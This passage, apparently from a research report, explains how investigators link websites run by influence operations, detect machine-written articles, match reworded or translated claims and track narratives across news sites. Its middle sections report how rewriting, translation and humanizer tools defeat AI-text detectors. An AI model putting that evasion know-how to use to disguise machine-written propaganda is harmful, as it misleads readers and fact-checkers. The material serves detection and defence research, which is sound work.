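| 2, "associative" | Neighbouring IP addresses, similar server settings, lists of authorised advertising sellers | The sites use the same hosting company or advertising network |
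| 3, "tertiary" | Design code, publishing software | The sites use the same template, or both run WordPress |

The label "conclusive" is an overstatement. The guide says that tier 1 clues are strong only "when valid", and it includes domain suffixes such as .com and .de in that tier even though it warns that they can't establish a connection alone.

Most false links between sites come from shared infrastructure. Hundreds of unrelated sites can have the same IP address because their owners use the same cheap hosting company. Cloudflare, a service that protects websites from attack, relays traffic between a site and its visitors, so an investigator sees Cloudflare's address instead of the server's. It may also put unrelated customers on one certificate. The guide describes an analyst who finds several sites with the same Facebook advertising code. These sites also share certificates and IP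 addresses with many others, but only because all of them use Cloudflare. The analyst keeps the sites that share the advertising code and discards the rest.

The same caution applies to DC Weekly, which Linvill and Warren connected to John Mark Dougan partly through a server address. A shared address would be strong evidence if Dougan alone rented the server, but very weak evidence if the server had hundreds of customers.

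The CGTN fronts show how an investigator can combine clues. In the records Fulde-Hardy published, eight of the 11 domains used the same certificate. Actu Méridien did not, but it shared a Google advertising code with Viet World Now, which shared a Facebook code with Newspaper Amigo, one of the eight. Either code might have belonged to an advertising agency with several clients, but the other evidence makes that unlikely. All 11 domains used the same registrar and had similar designs, and ten had been created on a handful of days in December 2024 and March 2025. Ten also shared a network number, 16509, but that adds almost nothing because it belongs to Amazon and covers a huge number of unrelated sites.

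### Articles that appear at the same minute

Publication times can reveal a connection even when sites share no codes. On 26 June 2025, CGTN published an article at 4:30 a.m. Beijing time. The source code of the ten active fronts showed the same publication minute for their versions, which were in English, French, Spanish and Vietnamese. A site that published at random times of day would match CGTN's publication minute for about one article in 1,440. The fronts matched it systematically, so coincidence is not a plausible explanation.

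The matching timestamps do not prove that the operators saw CGTN's articles before publication. Ten adaptations in four languages with the same timestamp as the original might suggest that someone inside CGTN supplied the text early. But the time in a page's code is whatever the publishing software writes there, so an outsider's program could have copied the timestamps along with the articles, even if the fronts published an hour later. To prove early access, an investigator would need an independent record of when the pages went online, such as one from a search engine or web archive. The timestamps do show that the sites had an automated connection to CGTN's output.

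Each article also ended with a "Reference(s)" box that linked to the CGTN original, so readers who scrolled down could find the source of the text. The sites' operators were therefore mainly hiding their own identity.

### How detectors recognise machine writing

Fulde-Hardy judged that AI had written the fronts' articles, partly because of their style, which included openings such as "In a dazzling display of". According to Domino Theory, Viginum noticed that sentence length and punctuation varied unusually little. Programs that detect AI text look for similar regularities, though in different ways.

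Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model works by assigning a probability to each possible next word, and a text that a model wrote tends to consist of words that a similar model would consider likely. Perplexity measures how far a text departs from this. For a text of N words, its logarithm is

log PPL = −(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ)

where p(wᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to word i after reading the words before it. Low perplexity suggests machine writing. It can also mean that a person wrote something formulaic, such as a weather report, and an odd instruction can make a model write something surprising. Binoculars, a widely used detector, therefore divides the text's perplexity by a measure of how surprising one model finds another model's predictions for the same passage. Fast-DetectGPT checks whether the words in the text are more probable than other words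 the model might have chosen in their place.

Commercial detectors such as Pangram learn to tell human from machine writing by training on large collections of both. By late 2026 the best general-purpose models could do this equally well. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, compared detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets. Pangram 4.1 caught 97 per cent of the fully AI-written texts, as did Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with a simple prompt. Of 9,687 English texts reliably known to be written by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one (about 0.01 per cent).

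These false-positive rates are very low, but they may not hold for news sites around the world. The researchers excluded all non-English texts from that calculation because they suspected that machine translation had affected some of them. Gemini also flagged 0.5 per cent of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had classified as human-written, although newer models may have written some of these. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker.

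### Edited and translated text

Operators often have a model rewrite an existing article, as DC Weekly's did, and the resulting text is harder to detect. In a smaller sample that Desai and colleagues gave to every model, the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google recognised 96 to 99 per cent of fully AI-written texts, but only 77 to 81 per cent of texts with human ideas and AI wording. Some of those misses matter less, because the study counted even very light edits as AI writing.

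Detectors that rely on predictability do much worse. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT caught 91 to 94 per cent of directly generated text, but only 15 to 31 per cent of human text that a model had rewritten, at a 1 per cent false positive rate in both cases. In their own test, they had two 2026 models rewrite passages by US government agencies in a stereotypical AI style. Both detectors usually rated the human original as more machine-like than the rewrite, which is worse than guessing.

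Humanizers make detection harder still. Wang and colleagues tested five detectors on humanized passages. At a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, the best detector caught 57 per cent of the passages, and the others caught between 5 and 20 per cent. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, found an even larger drop with two commercial detectors, GPTZero and an earlier version of Pangram. They had a model polish or rewrite the abstracts of 642 academic articles, then ran the results through a humanizer. The detectors flagged 4 per cent or fewer of the humanized abstracts.

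Before the abstracts were humanized, the detectors had flagged between 38 and 80 per cent of those that the model had only polished. A scholar who openly used AI to improve her English would therefore have been far more likely to be flagged than someone who generated a whole text and paid to disguise it. Small newsrooms face the same problem if their reporters use AI to tidy up articles written in a second language. Among recent abstracts that the model had not altered, Pangram flagged 2 per cent in chemistry and 27 per cent in theology. Some of those authors may have used AI, but theologians also use long, abstract words, which tend to accompany high scores.

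Karr and colleagues did not test translation, and there is little evidence on it. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, had GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles into 12 languages and ran Pangram on the results. Pangram's classification of the translation matched that of the English original in 83 per cent of cases. When the two differed, translation was much more likely to have hidden AI use than to have caused a false alarm. Agreement was lowest, at 75 per cent, for Vietnamese, one of the languages the CGTN fronts used.

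In the same test, Pangram generally still classified human-written articles as human after GPT-4.1 had translated them. If that holds for other translation models, a detector would miss cases where an operator uses a model to translate a human-written Russian article into Spanish.

### Machine writing in ordinary newspapers

AI-written text would be weak evidence of an influence operation even if detectors were perfect, because honest publishers use AI too. Russell and colleagues ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. It labelled 5.2 per cent as AI-generated and 3.9 per cent as a mix of human and AI writing, about 17,000 articles in total.

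Few of these flags are likely to be false alarms. Pangram's makers, two of whom helped write the study, report a false-positive rate of 0.001 per cent on news, and outside researchers measured 0.08 per cent. Russell and colleagues also ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion articles that three national newspapers published before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT, and it flagged five. At that rate, about 190 of the newspaper articles in the study would be false alarms. National opinion articles may not be representative of local news, but the true rate would have to be many times higher to explain most of the flags.

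AI use was more common in small newspapers, the kind of outlet where investigators look for planted stories. Pangram flagged 9.3 per cent of articles in papers with a circulation below 100,000, and 1.7 per cent in larger ones. It flagged 8 per cent of articles in English and 31 per cent in other languages, mainly Spanish. Much of the AI use was for routine work. At Advance Publications, a large newspaper group, Pangram flagged 81 per cent of weather stories.

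The detector flags 9 per cent of ordinary newspaper articles. Even if every planted article were machine-written and the detector caught them all, a flag would therefore multiply the odds that an article was planted by at most about 11. For articles in languages other than English, the limit would be about three. The real factors would be lower, because people write some planted articles and detectors miss some of the rest.

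Failure to disclose AI use is not a much better clue. In a sample of 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, only seven disclosed it. The audit also found a newspaper, the Argonaut, that consisted entirely of AI-generated articles credited to invented reporters. The researchers could find no information about its staff. It closely resembles a CopyCop site, but nothing in the study suggests that a government was behind it.

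A network of linked pages full of machine-written stories can also be a business. Lead Stories' *Good Morning Vietspam* (2026) describes a Belgian and Dutch investigation of more than 750 Facebook pages, run from Vietnam, that spammed Belgian users with AI-generated stories. Similar pages targeted Americans.

### From linked sites to a state

Shared codes can show that one operator runs several sites, but that operator could be a government employee, a contractor, a spammer or an enthusiast. To attribute the sites to a state, investigators need to identify a person or company that controls them, and then show that the state employs, pays or directs that person or company.

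Fulde-Hardy came close to identifying who ran the CGTN fronts. The certificate of one domain, videostory.com, named a state-owned company that CGTN and its parent broadcaster had set up together in 2010. Four of the five Facebook pages had managers in China. One of the pages' advertisements named a beneficiary who appeared to match the LinkedIn profile of an employee at CGTN's digital arm, but Graphika could not confirm the match. It concluded that the operators were very likely in China but did not name an organisation.

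Ten months later, Viginum supplied the missing evidence, a login trace that connected Actu Méridien's administrator to a project manager at CGTN. Domino Theory reports that the man's public page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, included projects for connecting websites to language models. This matched what investigators already knew about how the fronts worked. Because CGTN belongs to the Chinese state, investigators did not also have to find a payment or contract to link the site to the state. Evidence that CGTN staff ran a site still doesn't show who above them approved it.

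Attributing sites to a state is much harder when a private company stands between them. Graphika's *Glass Onion* describes suspected ties between Chinese companies and the state, based partly on the fact that Spamouflage, a long-running network of fake accounts that promotes Beijing's views, shared articles from the companies' sites. The inference is reasonable, but fake accounts can share an article without its publisher's involvement. Invoices, contracts or messages between the company and officials would be stronger evidence. Hacked correspondence, for example, linked Doppelgänger to Russia's Presidential Administration.

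Technical traces may also link an operation to a country but not to its government. In June 2026, Viginum published a report on Rokh Solis, an operation that had targeted France's municipal elections that March. According to IRIS (2026), a French research institute, some of the sites had Hebrew characters in their metadata, and some of the social media accounts were based in Israel. Some accounts had also shared posts associated with ELNET, a pro-Israeli organisation. These details support Viginum's conclusion that the operation involved someone in Israel. They don't show whether that person worked for the government, for a foreign client or alone, and a careful impostor could have planted the Hebrew characters.

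The French agency classifies both Rokh Solis and Storm-1516 as a *mode opératoire informationnel*, roughly a way of conducting information operations. The term groups operations by their methods, so analysts can apply it before they know who gives the orders. SGDSN used it even while calling Storm-1516 Russian.

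## Matching claims that have been reworded or translated

Two articles can make the same claims in almost entirely different words, as DC Weekly's rewritten articles and their sources did. Claim matching compares the claims instead of the wording. Fact-checkers developed it to avoid checking the same falsehood twice, and investigators can use it to follow a planted story as other sites reword and translate it.

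### What counts as a match

Claim matching means deciding whether two statements make the same claim. Researchers usually ask whether the same evidence would settle both. Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga (2025), in *Zero-shot and Few-shot Learning with Instruction-following LLMs for Claim Matching*, call "the sky is blue" and "the sky is red" a definite match, because looking at the sky is enough to check either. *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* (2024), a survey, instead counts two statements as matching if the same fact-check can address both. This test is slightly looser, because a long fact-check may deal with several claims that need different evidence.

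Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has used a stricter definition. *Searching News Media for Repeated Claims* (Corney, 2022) defines two claims as matching if they have the same truth conditions, meaning that they would be true in exactly the same circumstances. This is close to requiring the same meaning, and the two statements about the sky fail the test. Some researchers use a third test, asking language models whether two statements refer to the same event. The three tests often give different results.

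| Pair of statements | Same evidence? | Same meaning? | Same event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The minister resigned on Monday" and "On Monday the minister stepped down" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The minister resigned on Monday" and "The minister did not resign on Monday" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "The minister resigned on Monday" and "The minister's resignation cost her party votes" | No | No | Yes |
| "Unemployment fell last month", printed in May and again in September | No | No, despite identical words | No |

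The evidence test is the most useful of the three for tracing a planted story. It groups variants and denials of a claim together, so an investigator can see everything published about the claim, and it leaves out other stories about the same event.

### From an article to an alert

An invented example shows how a typical system works. A fake newspaper reports that a defence minister, Ilona Marek, bought a villa near Nice for €4 million in March. A fact-checker looks up the villa in French land records, finds that it has belonged to someone else for years, and enters the claim in a database as false. Four more articles then appear, with these main statements:

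- An AI rewording: "Defence chief Ilona Marek became the owner of a €4 million Riviera home this spring."
- A Spanish translation with a different price, which in English would read: "Defence minister Ilona Marek bought a villa near Nice in March for €14 million."
- A newspaper's report on the fact-check: "Ilona Marek did not buy a villa near Nice, land records show."
- A true story: "Defence minister Ilona Marek attended a security conference in Nice in March."

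The system first splits each article into statements and drops those that nobody could check, such as an opinion that Marek should resign. A sentence may contain several claims, and a system that keeps them together can miss a match. In Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga's tests, language models sometimes rejected a correct match because one of the texts contained an extra claim.

Next, the system computes an embedding of each claim. The usual way to compare two of these lists of numbers, a and b, is cosine similarity:

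cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers in position i of each list. The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24 / (5 × 5), or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. A multilingual model gives a Spanish claim and its English equivalent similar embeddings, so the system can compare them directly, or it can translate everything into English first.

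The system then retrieves the database entries most similar to the new claim, perhaps 50. Many systems also use BM25, an older formula that scores texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. A slower model, the reranker, then reads the new claim alongside each candidate and puts the best matches at the top. It can reorder the candidates but can't add an entry that retrieval missed. In *MultiMind at SemEval-2025 Task 7*, for example, Abootorabi, Ghahramani Kure and colleagues (2025) gave their reranker only 15 candidates for each post.

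Finally, a language model decides whether the claim matches each leading candidate, and a person reviews the result. The table shows how the four statements about Marek might compare with the database entry. The similarity scores are invented.

| Statement | Similarity to the entry | Would the same evidence settle both? | Does it support the planted claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rewording | 0.88 | Yes | Yes |
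| Report on the fact-check | 0.84 | Yes | No, it denies it |
| Spanish version | 0.81 | Yes | Yes, with another price |
| Conference in Nice | 0.72 | No | No, it is about something else |

The first three statements match the entry and one another. The Spanish version still matches because the land records show that Marek didn't buy the villa at either price. If the translator had changed the villa's location to Marbella, French land records could not have settled the claim, so it would not have matched, although readers would probably have recognised the story.

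A system can use a similarity threshold to decide which candidates to send to the next stage. With a threshold of 0.70, all four statements would pass, including the irrelevant one about the conference. A threshold of 0.80 would remove that statement, but 0.86 would also remove the Spanish version and the denial. A higher threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall.

No threshold could keep both versions of the planted claim and remove the denial, because the denial's score lies between theirs. A match means that two texts address the same claim, but it does not show whether either endorses it. A newspaper article debunking the villa story matches the database entry as well as an article from the site that invented it, so someone still has to judge each text's stance.

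### Why thresholds don't transfer

In practice, the similarity scores of matching and non-matching claims are harder to separate. In *Claim2Vec*, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2026) measured these scores for BGE-M3, a widely used multilingual embedding model. The average was 0.78 for matching pairs and 0.58 for pairs that looked alike but did not match. After they trained the model further on 28,000 matching pairs, the averages were 0.80 and 0.48.

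The wider gap makes it easier to choose a threshold, but an average is a poor guide to the hardest pairs. Before the extra training, the researchers' software used BGE-M3's embeddings and split one set of matching claims into three groups. Some claims mentioned a "heart attack" and others "heart poison", and some were in Serbo-Croatian and the rest in Spanish or English.

A similarity threshold that works well for one model may be useless for another. *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues, 2025) found that the top result from the Multilingual E5 model nearly always scored between 0.8 and 1.0, but was the right fact-check for only 39 per cent of social media posts. A stray piece of JavaScript in the database was the top result for 12 posts, with an average similarity of 0.81, a score that would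 be typical of a genuine match from BGE-M3.

### Tests that ask whether two claims match

In the simplest tests, a program decides whether two claims match. Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga built a set of 1,000 English pairs for such tests. Each of the 500 matching pairs contained a tweet and the claim that the fact-checking site Snopes had checked in response to it. To make the 500 non-matching pairs, they combined each tweet with a claim from a different fact-check, then inspected the pairs by hand.

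A follow-up, *Agent-based Automated Claim Matching with Instruction-following LLMs* (2025), used one small language model to write the instructions for another. Llama 3 8B used ten examples to write a prompt asking whether two statements described "the same event, topic, or idea". Mistral 7B then used the prompt and the same examples to judge the 1,000 pairs. It reached an F1 of 96.9 per cent, averaged over matches and non-matches, with about 31 wrong answers. The earlier study reached 97.2 per cent with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and instructions the researchers adapted from related tasks.

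Results are likely to be worse outside the test for two reasons. The 96.9 per cent was the highest score among 30 combinations of prompt and model, all tested on the same pairs, so some of its lead may be luck. Llama's own F1 with the winning prompt was only 76.6 per cent. More importantly, most of the non-matching pairs were probably easy, since a random tweet and fact-check seldom have much in common. A real system mostly has to reject candidates that retrieval has already selected for their similarity, such as the story about Marek's conference. The researchers suggest that existing datasets may not be challenging enough.

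Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga found that the models sometimes matched unrelated claims by inventing a logical connection between them. But when Mistral used Llama's prompts, it mainly made the opposite mistake, rejecting claims that did match because some details differed.

The models also had trouble with claims that contradicted each other. One claim was that *Friends* would stay on Netflix throughout 2019, and another was that it would disappear after 2018. Netflix's announcement would be enough to check both, but each model rejected the pair under one of the prompts because the claims disagreed. A system that makes this mistake could miss the denial in the Marek example, and perhaps the Spanish version with its different price.

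The earlier study found a comparable case with numbers. One text said that motorway cameras would fine anyone driving over 70 miles an hour, while the other gave 72. Several models classified the claims as not matching, and Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga concede that a person might reasonably do the same. Some of the remaining errors are therefore disagreements about what counts as a match, which a better model would not necessarily resolve.

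The wording of the question also matters. When asked whether one statement was "true or false" given another, some models fact-checked the claims instead of comparing them.

The earlier study also compared language models with a plain similarity threshold, which was about 77 per cent accurate. This comparison is unfair because the researchers set the threshold at the median similarity of matching pairs in a separate sample, so it would miss about half of all matches. Even if it got every non-matching pair right, its expected accuracy would be only about 75 per cent. A lower threshold might have done considerably better.

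### Tests that search a database

Other tests measure how well a system finds the right fact-check among thousands. Researchers set up this task in 2020 with English claims, mainly about American politics. *Claim Matching Beyond English to Scale Global Fact-Checking* (2021) extended the work to languages with less training data and to matching social media posts with one another.

The largest recent comparison was a 2025 competition, which Peng, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 7*, describe. Teams received social media posts that fact-checkers had linked to at least one fact-check. For each post, a system had to return ten fact-checked claims from a database. The organisers scored the results by success at ten:

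success@10 = posts with at least one right claim in the top ten / all posts

In one part of the competition, each post and its fact-check were in the same language. The best system succeeded for 96.0 per cent of 4,276 posts, averaged over ten languages, compared with 81.2 per cent for BM25 alone. In the cross-language part, the best system succeeded for 85.9 per cent of 4,000 posts and BM25 for 60.3 per cent.

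The cross-language figure probably overstates how well the systems match claims across languages. The organisers deliberately included some same-language pairs so that teams could not simply ignore fact-checks in a post's own language. By their counts, these made up 1,923 of the 5,322 test pairs, or 36 per cent. Another 44 per cent were Hindi posts with English fact-checks. The figure is therefore little guide to how well the systems would match, for example, a Vietnamese article with a French fact-check.

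Scores for individual languages are also hard to compare, partly because the databases differ in size. The best team found a matching claim for every Malay post but for only 91.6 per cent of English ones, and it had 686 fact-checked claims to search in Malay and 145,287 in English. Peng and colleagues also report that systems generally did worse in Turkish and Polish, which they had left out of the training data. Database size does not explain that result, because the best team scored 94.8 per cent in Turkish and 92.6 per cent in Polish, but 97.4 per cent in Spanish and 98.6 per cent in Arabic, which had larger databases.

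Success at ten suits a fact-checker willing to read ten results. As *UWBa at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025) points out, it gives the same credit for a right answer in third place as for one in tenth. In Vykopal and colleagues' test, Multilingual E5 put a right fact-check in the top ten for 83 per cent of posts but put one first for only 39 per cent, so an automatic system that acted on the first result would have been wrong most of the time.

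A language model can help decide which results are relevant. When Vykopal and colleagues used Qwen3 8B, a small open model, for this, the share of posts for which the first choice was correct rose to 63 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B made almost no difference.

Success at ten can't measure false alarms either, because every post in the competition had a matching fact-check. Most articles on the web don't repeat a claim that anyone has checked, and a system that always returns ten results will return ten wrong ones for each of those articles.

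### Rewording, changed names and denials

In *When Claims Evolve*, Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) tested how well matching copes with AI rewriting. They had GPT-4o edit tweets in several ways and discard any version that the original fact-check no longer fitted. They then tested 12 retrieval methods, with a reranker, on the original and edited tweets. They measured performance by mean average precision, which is higher when the right fact-check ranks nearer the top. If there is only one right answer, ranking it first scores 1, second 1/2 and third 1/3.

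In the test with short fact-checked claims, AI rewording changed the overall score by less than two percentage points in either direction, whichever method the researchers used. Some rewrites improved the score, probably because the model turned an untidy tweet into the kind of plain sentence that fact-checkers write. Rewriting a well-edited news article would not have that benefit. Still, rewording that defeats string matching seems to be a minor obstacle for these methods.

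Changing the names in a claim caused more trouble. The researchers replaced people and organisations with nicknames or with substitutes suited to another audience, such as Oxford for Harvard. Replacing every name lowered the system's overall score by 4 to 19 points when it had to find a full fact-check article. Someone adapting a planted story for readers in another country might well make such changes.

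Adding a single "not" lowered one embedding model's retrieval score by 27 points but barely changed the scores of several others. The sensitive model had been trained to keep contradictory sentences apart, which is useful for some tasks but makes a denial hard to find. Investigators who want to collect both copies and rebuttals of a story need a model that wasn't trained this way.

The largest drop in scores came from using different data. The strongest embedding model scored about 0.97 on familiar kinds of tweets but only 0.64 on 721 claims from Meedan, a non-profit that helps fact-checkers answer questions on WhatsApp and other platforms. These claims were much longer than the tweets and came from another period, so unfamiliarity alone may not explain the difference. The lower score is still a better guide to how a system might perform in use than a high score on familiar data.

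### Bias towards English and towards popular claims

Matching is most useful to investigators if it works equally well in every language a story passes through. Vykopal and colleagues tested six open models on 16,000 pairs of posts and fact-checked claims in 20 languages. Only 16 per cent of the pairs were relevant, so the researchers used a score that weighted the relevant and irrelevant groups equally. With instructions in English, the models' average score was 67 per cent when the post and claim were in the same language and 61 per cent when they were not.

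The researchers then translated the instructions. When the prompt was a bare question with no explanation of the task, most models did better if it was in English, and Qwen3 14B lost 9 points in the same-language test when the question was in the language of the texts. When the prompt briefly explained the task, however, translated instructions were on average 2 points better than English ones, and Gemma 3 27B gained almost 11. The researchers interpret this as a bias towards English that better prompts can reduce. The size and even the direction of the effect depend on the model, so anyone who deploys a system needs to test it in the languages they intend to monitor.

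Vykopal and colleagues also describe a "retrieval bias", a tendency to return certain fact-checks repeatedly whether or not they are relevant. The clearest example is the JavaScript fragment, which cannot have been the right answer for any post. They also found that claims about COVID-19 and Ukraine came up especially often, but this is weaker evidence of bias because those subjects were common in the data. If the bias is real, it would matter most for obscure stories, because a famous fact-check might rank above the right one.

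### Newer models

Most of the models in these studies were small even by 2025 standards, and current ones would probably judge pairs better. Some evidence from 2026 comes from a related task, finding the scientific paper behind a social media claim. *Claim2Source at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) used Kimi-K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, to choose the candidate paper that best supported the claim. The team added this step because a paper can closely resemble a claim without supporting it. *SciClaimSeekers at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) combined word-based and embedding-based retrieval, used a language model to rerank the results, and scored 64.39 per cent. Its measure is similar to the one Magomere and colleagues used, except that a correct answer ranked below fifth scores zero. Informal posts and scientific prose differ more than two news reports do, so the score can't be applied to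 planted stories.

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) studied a system that also decides whether a claim is true. When the evidence was easy to find, one search retrieved all of it for 226 of 228 claims. The system still made 62 errors on these claims, 56 of them when it had all the evidence. It often erred by declining to give a verdict when the evidence was decisive. This suggests that better retrieval would add little for well-documented claims, and that developers should examine how their systems make the final decision.

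### Matching in use

Full Fact has used machine learning since 2016. In 2022, according to Corney, it compared 100,000 media sentences a day with claims it had recently checked. A small neural network combined embeddings, BM25 and the names in each text to estimate the probability of a match. Full Fact's supporters had labelled thousands of possible pairs, and retraining on these labels improved the system's precision.

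According to News Machines' *How Full Fact scales human fact checking with AI*, the charity makes 10 million sentence comparisons a day and finds only dozens of genuine matches, whereas half the pairs in Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga's test were matches. Full Fact's system now also uses generative AI. In one case, the charity found several members of Parliament repeating the same misleading claim about migrant numbers and asked them to correct the record. Users can also search for everything a person has said recently in the press, on social media or in Parliament, according to Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers*.

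Other organisations can license these tools, and the International Fact-Checking Network reported that Full Fact was offering them to American newsrooms before the 2026 midterm elections. Some newsrooms have built their own. ClaimCheck's *A starter pack of claim matching for fact-checking in five steps* explains how one group of journalists made a multilingual tool to catch politicians who repeat false claims on social media.

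Social media companies have used matching on a much larger scale. *Spotting the harmful needles in the haystack*, an article on how fact-checkers choose their subjects, cites an EU report that Meta used matching to label 27 million additional posts in six months of 2024. The figure doesn't show how many of those labels were correct. One fact-check can affect a huge number of posts, which also makes a wrong match more harmful.

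The same is true of Full Fact's 10 million comparisons. To judge a system in use, an outsider would need to know how many of its alerts staff rejected and how many repeated claims it missed, based on a sample checked by hand. Laboratory scores are a poor substitute, as the results on Meedan's claims suggest. Buyers should ask for both figures for each language and the kind of outlet they want to monitor.

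### Claims that nobody has recorded

Even a perfect matcher could find only claims already in its database. A group like Storm-1516 keeps inventing new stories, which no database contains until someone notices and records them.

Western media were fact-checking the Cartier story within days, but by then it had run in NetAfrique, *The Nation* and DC Weekly. A system that relied on published fact-checks could not have flagged those articles when they came out. It could only have found them afterward, by searching its archive, along with any later copies.

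An investigator doesn't have to wait for a fact-check, however, because the database can also hold unverified claims. If someone had entered the claim on the day the video appeared, a system that monitored the right sites might have found the copies in Burkina Faso and Nigeria soon after they were published. But that person would first have had to notice the only video on an obscure YouTube account.

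Fact-checkers can record only a small share of the claims in circulation. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 estimate of about 110,000 fact-checks a year worldwide. Many of these are available through ClaimReview, a standard machine-readable format for claims and verdicts. *Lost in Translation* (Quelle, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) notes that fact-checkers concentrate on claims that have already gone viral, and that almost half of the organisations in the International Fact-Checking Network work in English. A story in a small outlet in Burkina Faso is therefore much less likely to enter a fact-check database than one in a British tabloid.

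Quelle and colleagues also examined about 250,000 fact-checks in 95 languages and found that only 11.7 per cent of claims had been checked more than once. Matching can still be widely useful, because organisations have good reason not to check a claim again even if thousands of people repeat it. A third of the claims checked more than once appeared in more than one language, which shows that at least some falsehoods cross borders.

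Software can also compare new claims with one another and group those that match. If several obscure sites suddenly make the same claim, an investigator can look into it even if no one has fact-checked it. Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga built their embedding model for this kind of grouping, but tested it on claims that fact-checkers had already selected. In ordinary news, most groups would be true stories that many outlets had covered, so an investigator would still need other evidence to decide which to examine.

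Groups of matched claims can also become too broad. Quelle and colleagues found that claims drift as people repeat them, and change more when they pass between languages. The first version may match the second, and the second the third, even though the first and third no longer share any evidence. Software that merges matching pairs whenever they have a version in common will then put all three in one group.

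Another approach is to reuse the evidence in old fact-checks. *From Articles to Premises* (2026) describes a method that extracts individual facts from fact-check articles and rewrites them to make sense on their own. For example, a record of Marek's property might help to refute a later story about a yacht. In the study's retrieval test, though, the claims used as queries came from the same articles as the facts in the database, so it doesn't show how often old evidence helps with a newly invented story.

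If the people behind the villa story next claimed that Marek had bought a yacht in Croatia, the two claims would not match, because checking them would take different records. A reader would still recognise the same accusation of corruption in both.

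## Tracking narratives across thousands of news sites

To connect the invented stories about Ilona Marek's villa and yacht, software would have to recognise the narrative they share. Nobody can establish whether a narrative is true by checking a land register.

### Narratives built from true statements

*SemEval 2025 Task 10* (Piskorski, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2025) includes an example article headed "Killing Russian Culture". The article reports that after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Munich Philharmonic cut ties with the conductor Valery Gergiev, and Carnegie Hall in New York cancelled performances by the pianist Denis Matsuev. Both events happened, so a fact-checker would have to rate both claims true. But the article presents them as evidence of a wave of "Russophobia", and the annotators classified it under a narrative that portrays Russia as the victim. An article praising the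 two institutions for taking a stand could contain the same facts.

A text can also discuss a narrative without endorsing it. A newspaper article that investigates whether the West is hostile to Russian culture will mention Gergiev and Matsuev too, and its embedding will probably be close to that of "Killing Russian Culture". Claim matching has a similar problem with denials, but a denial usually contains a word such as "not". A writer's attitude to a narrative may show only in irony, scare quotes or the choice of facts.

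To track narratives, researchers tend to group texts on the same subject, then use stance detection to judge whether each text supports, opposes or is neutral towards something within that subject.

### From 29 million articles to 146,000 stories

*Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric, 2025) presents a system that does both and also estimates which sites copy from which. Its list of 2,061 reliable sites, 1,012 of mixed reliability and 1,003 unreliable ones came mainly from Media Bias/Fact Check, an American website that rates news outlets. These labels need some care, because the mixed group includes *The Guardian* as well as Fox News, and the unreliable group includes the *Daily Mail* as well as RT.

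The researchers visited all 4,076 sites daily from January 2022 to July 2023 and collected 29 million articles. Their software split each article into passages of at most 100 words, because one article often covers several subjects. It then computed an embedding for each of the 428 million passages.

The researchers grouped the passages using DP-Means, a clustering method that doesn't require the number of clusters to be set in advance. The program compares each passage with the centre of every existing cluster. If the closest centre has a cosine similarity of at least 0.50, the passage joins that cluster. Otherwise, it can start a new one. The program then recalculates the centres and repeats the process. This took the equivalent of 12 days on one high-end graphics processor.

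The researchers then discarded every cluster in which a single site produced half or more of the passages. This removed repeated page headers and author biographies, but it would also remove a planted story that only its first publisher ran. They call the remaining 146,212 clusters stories, and used a language model to summarise them.

A story here is coverage of one event or issue, so it should be narrower than a narrative. Ron DeSantis's announcement of his presidential run and a poll that put Nikki Haley ahead of him count as separate stories. In practice, some clusters were much broader. One of the largest on unreliable sites, with 9,094 articles, had the keywords "dictatorship", "democracy", "censorship" and "propaganda", and its summary described government control of American life in general.

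The researchers chose the threshold of 0.50 because it gave the best result, an F1 of 0.793, on a benchmark of English article pairs that people had graded for whether they covered the same story. The threshold is loose enough that two passages about different crashes can reach it. In an example the researchers give, two passages have a similarity of 0.50, but one describes a Tesla Model S that hit a fire engine and the other describes an investigation of a Model Y that killed a motorcyclist.

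The researchers also checked about 14,300 passages from 30 clusters by hand and found that 99.3 per cent fitted their cluster's summary and keywords. This is a good result, but a passage can fit a summary about Tesla crashes without being about the same crash as the others. The sample of clusters is also small, so even if the researchers picked them at random and all 30 were sound, up to about one in ten of all clusters could still be poor. The check also measures only precision, so it can't show how often the program split one story among several clusters.

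### Stance towards a name

To measure stance, the researchers took the 5,000 most common names and other nouns among the clusters' keywords as targets. A model then labelled passages as for, against or neutral towards each target they concerned, covering 96.3 million passage-target pairs. Its macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for the three labels, was 0.849 on a benchmark of news text and 0.781 on another benchmark with subjects that were absent from its training data. The second score may be a better guide to its performance here, since the model can't have trained on most of the 5,000 targets.

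The labels suggest that the groups of sites differ. The model classified 32 per cent of the relevant articles on unreliable sites as against Ukraine, compared with 18 per cent on mixed sites and 13 per cent on reliable ones.

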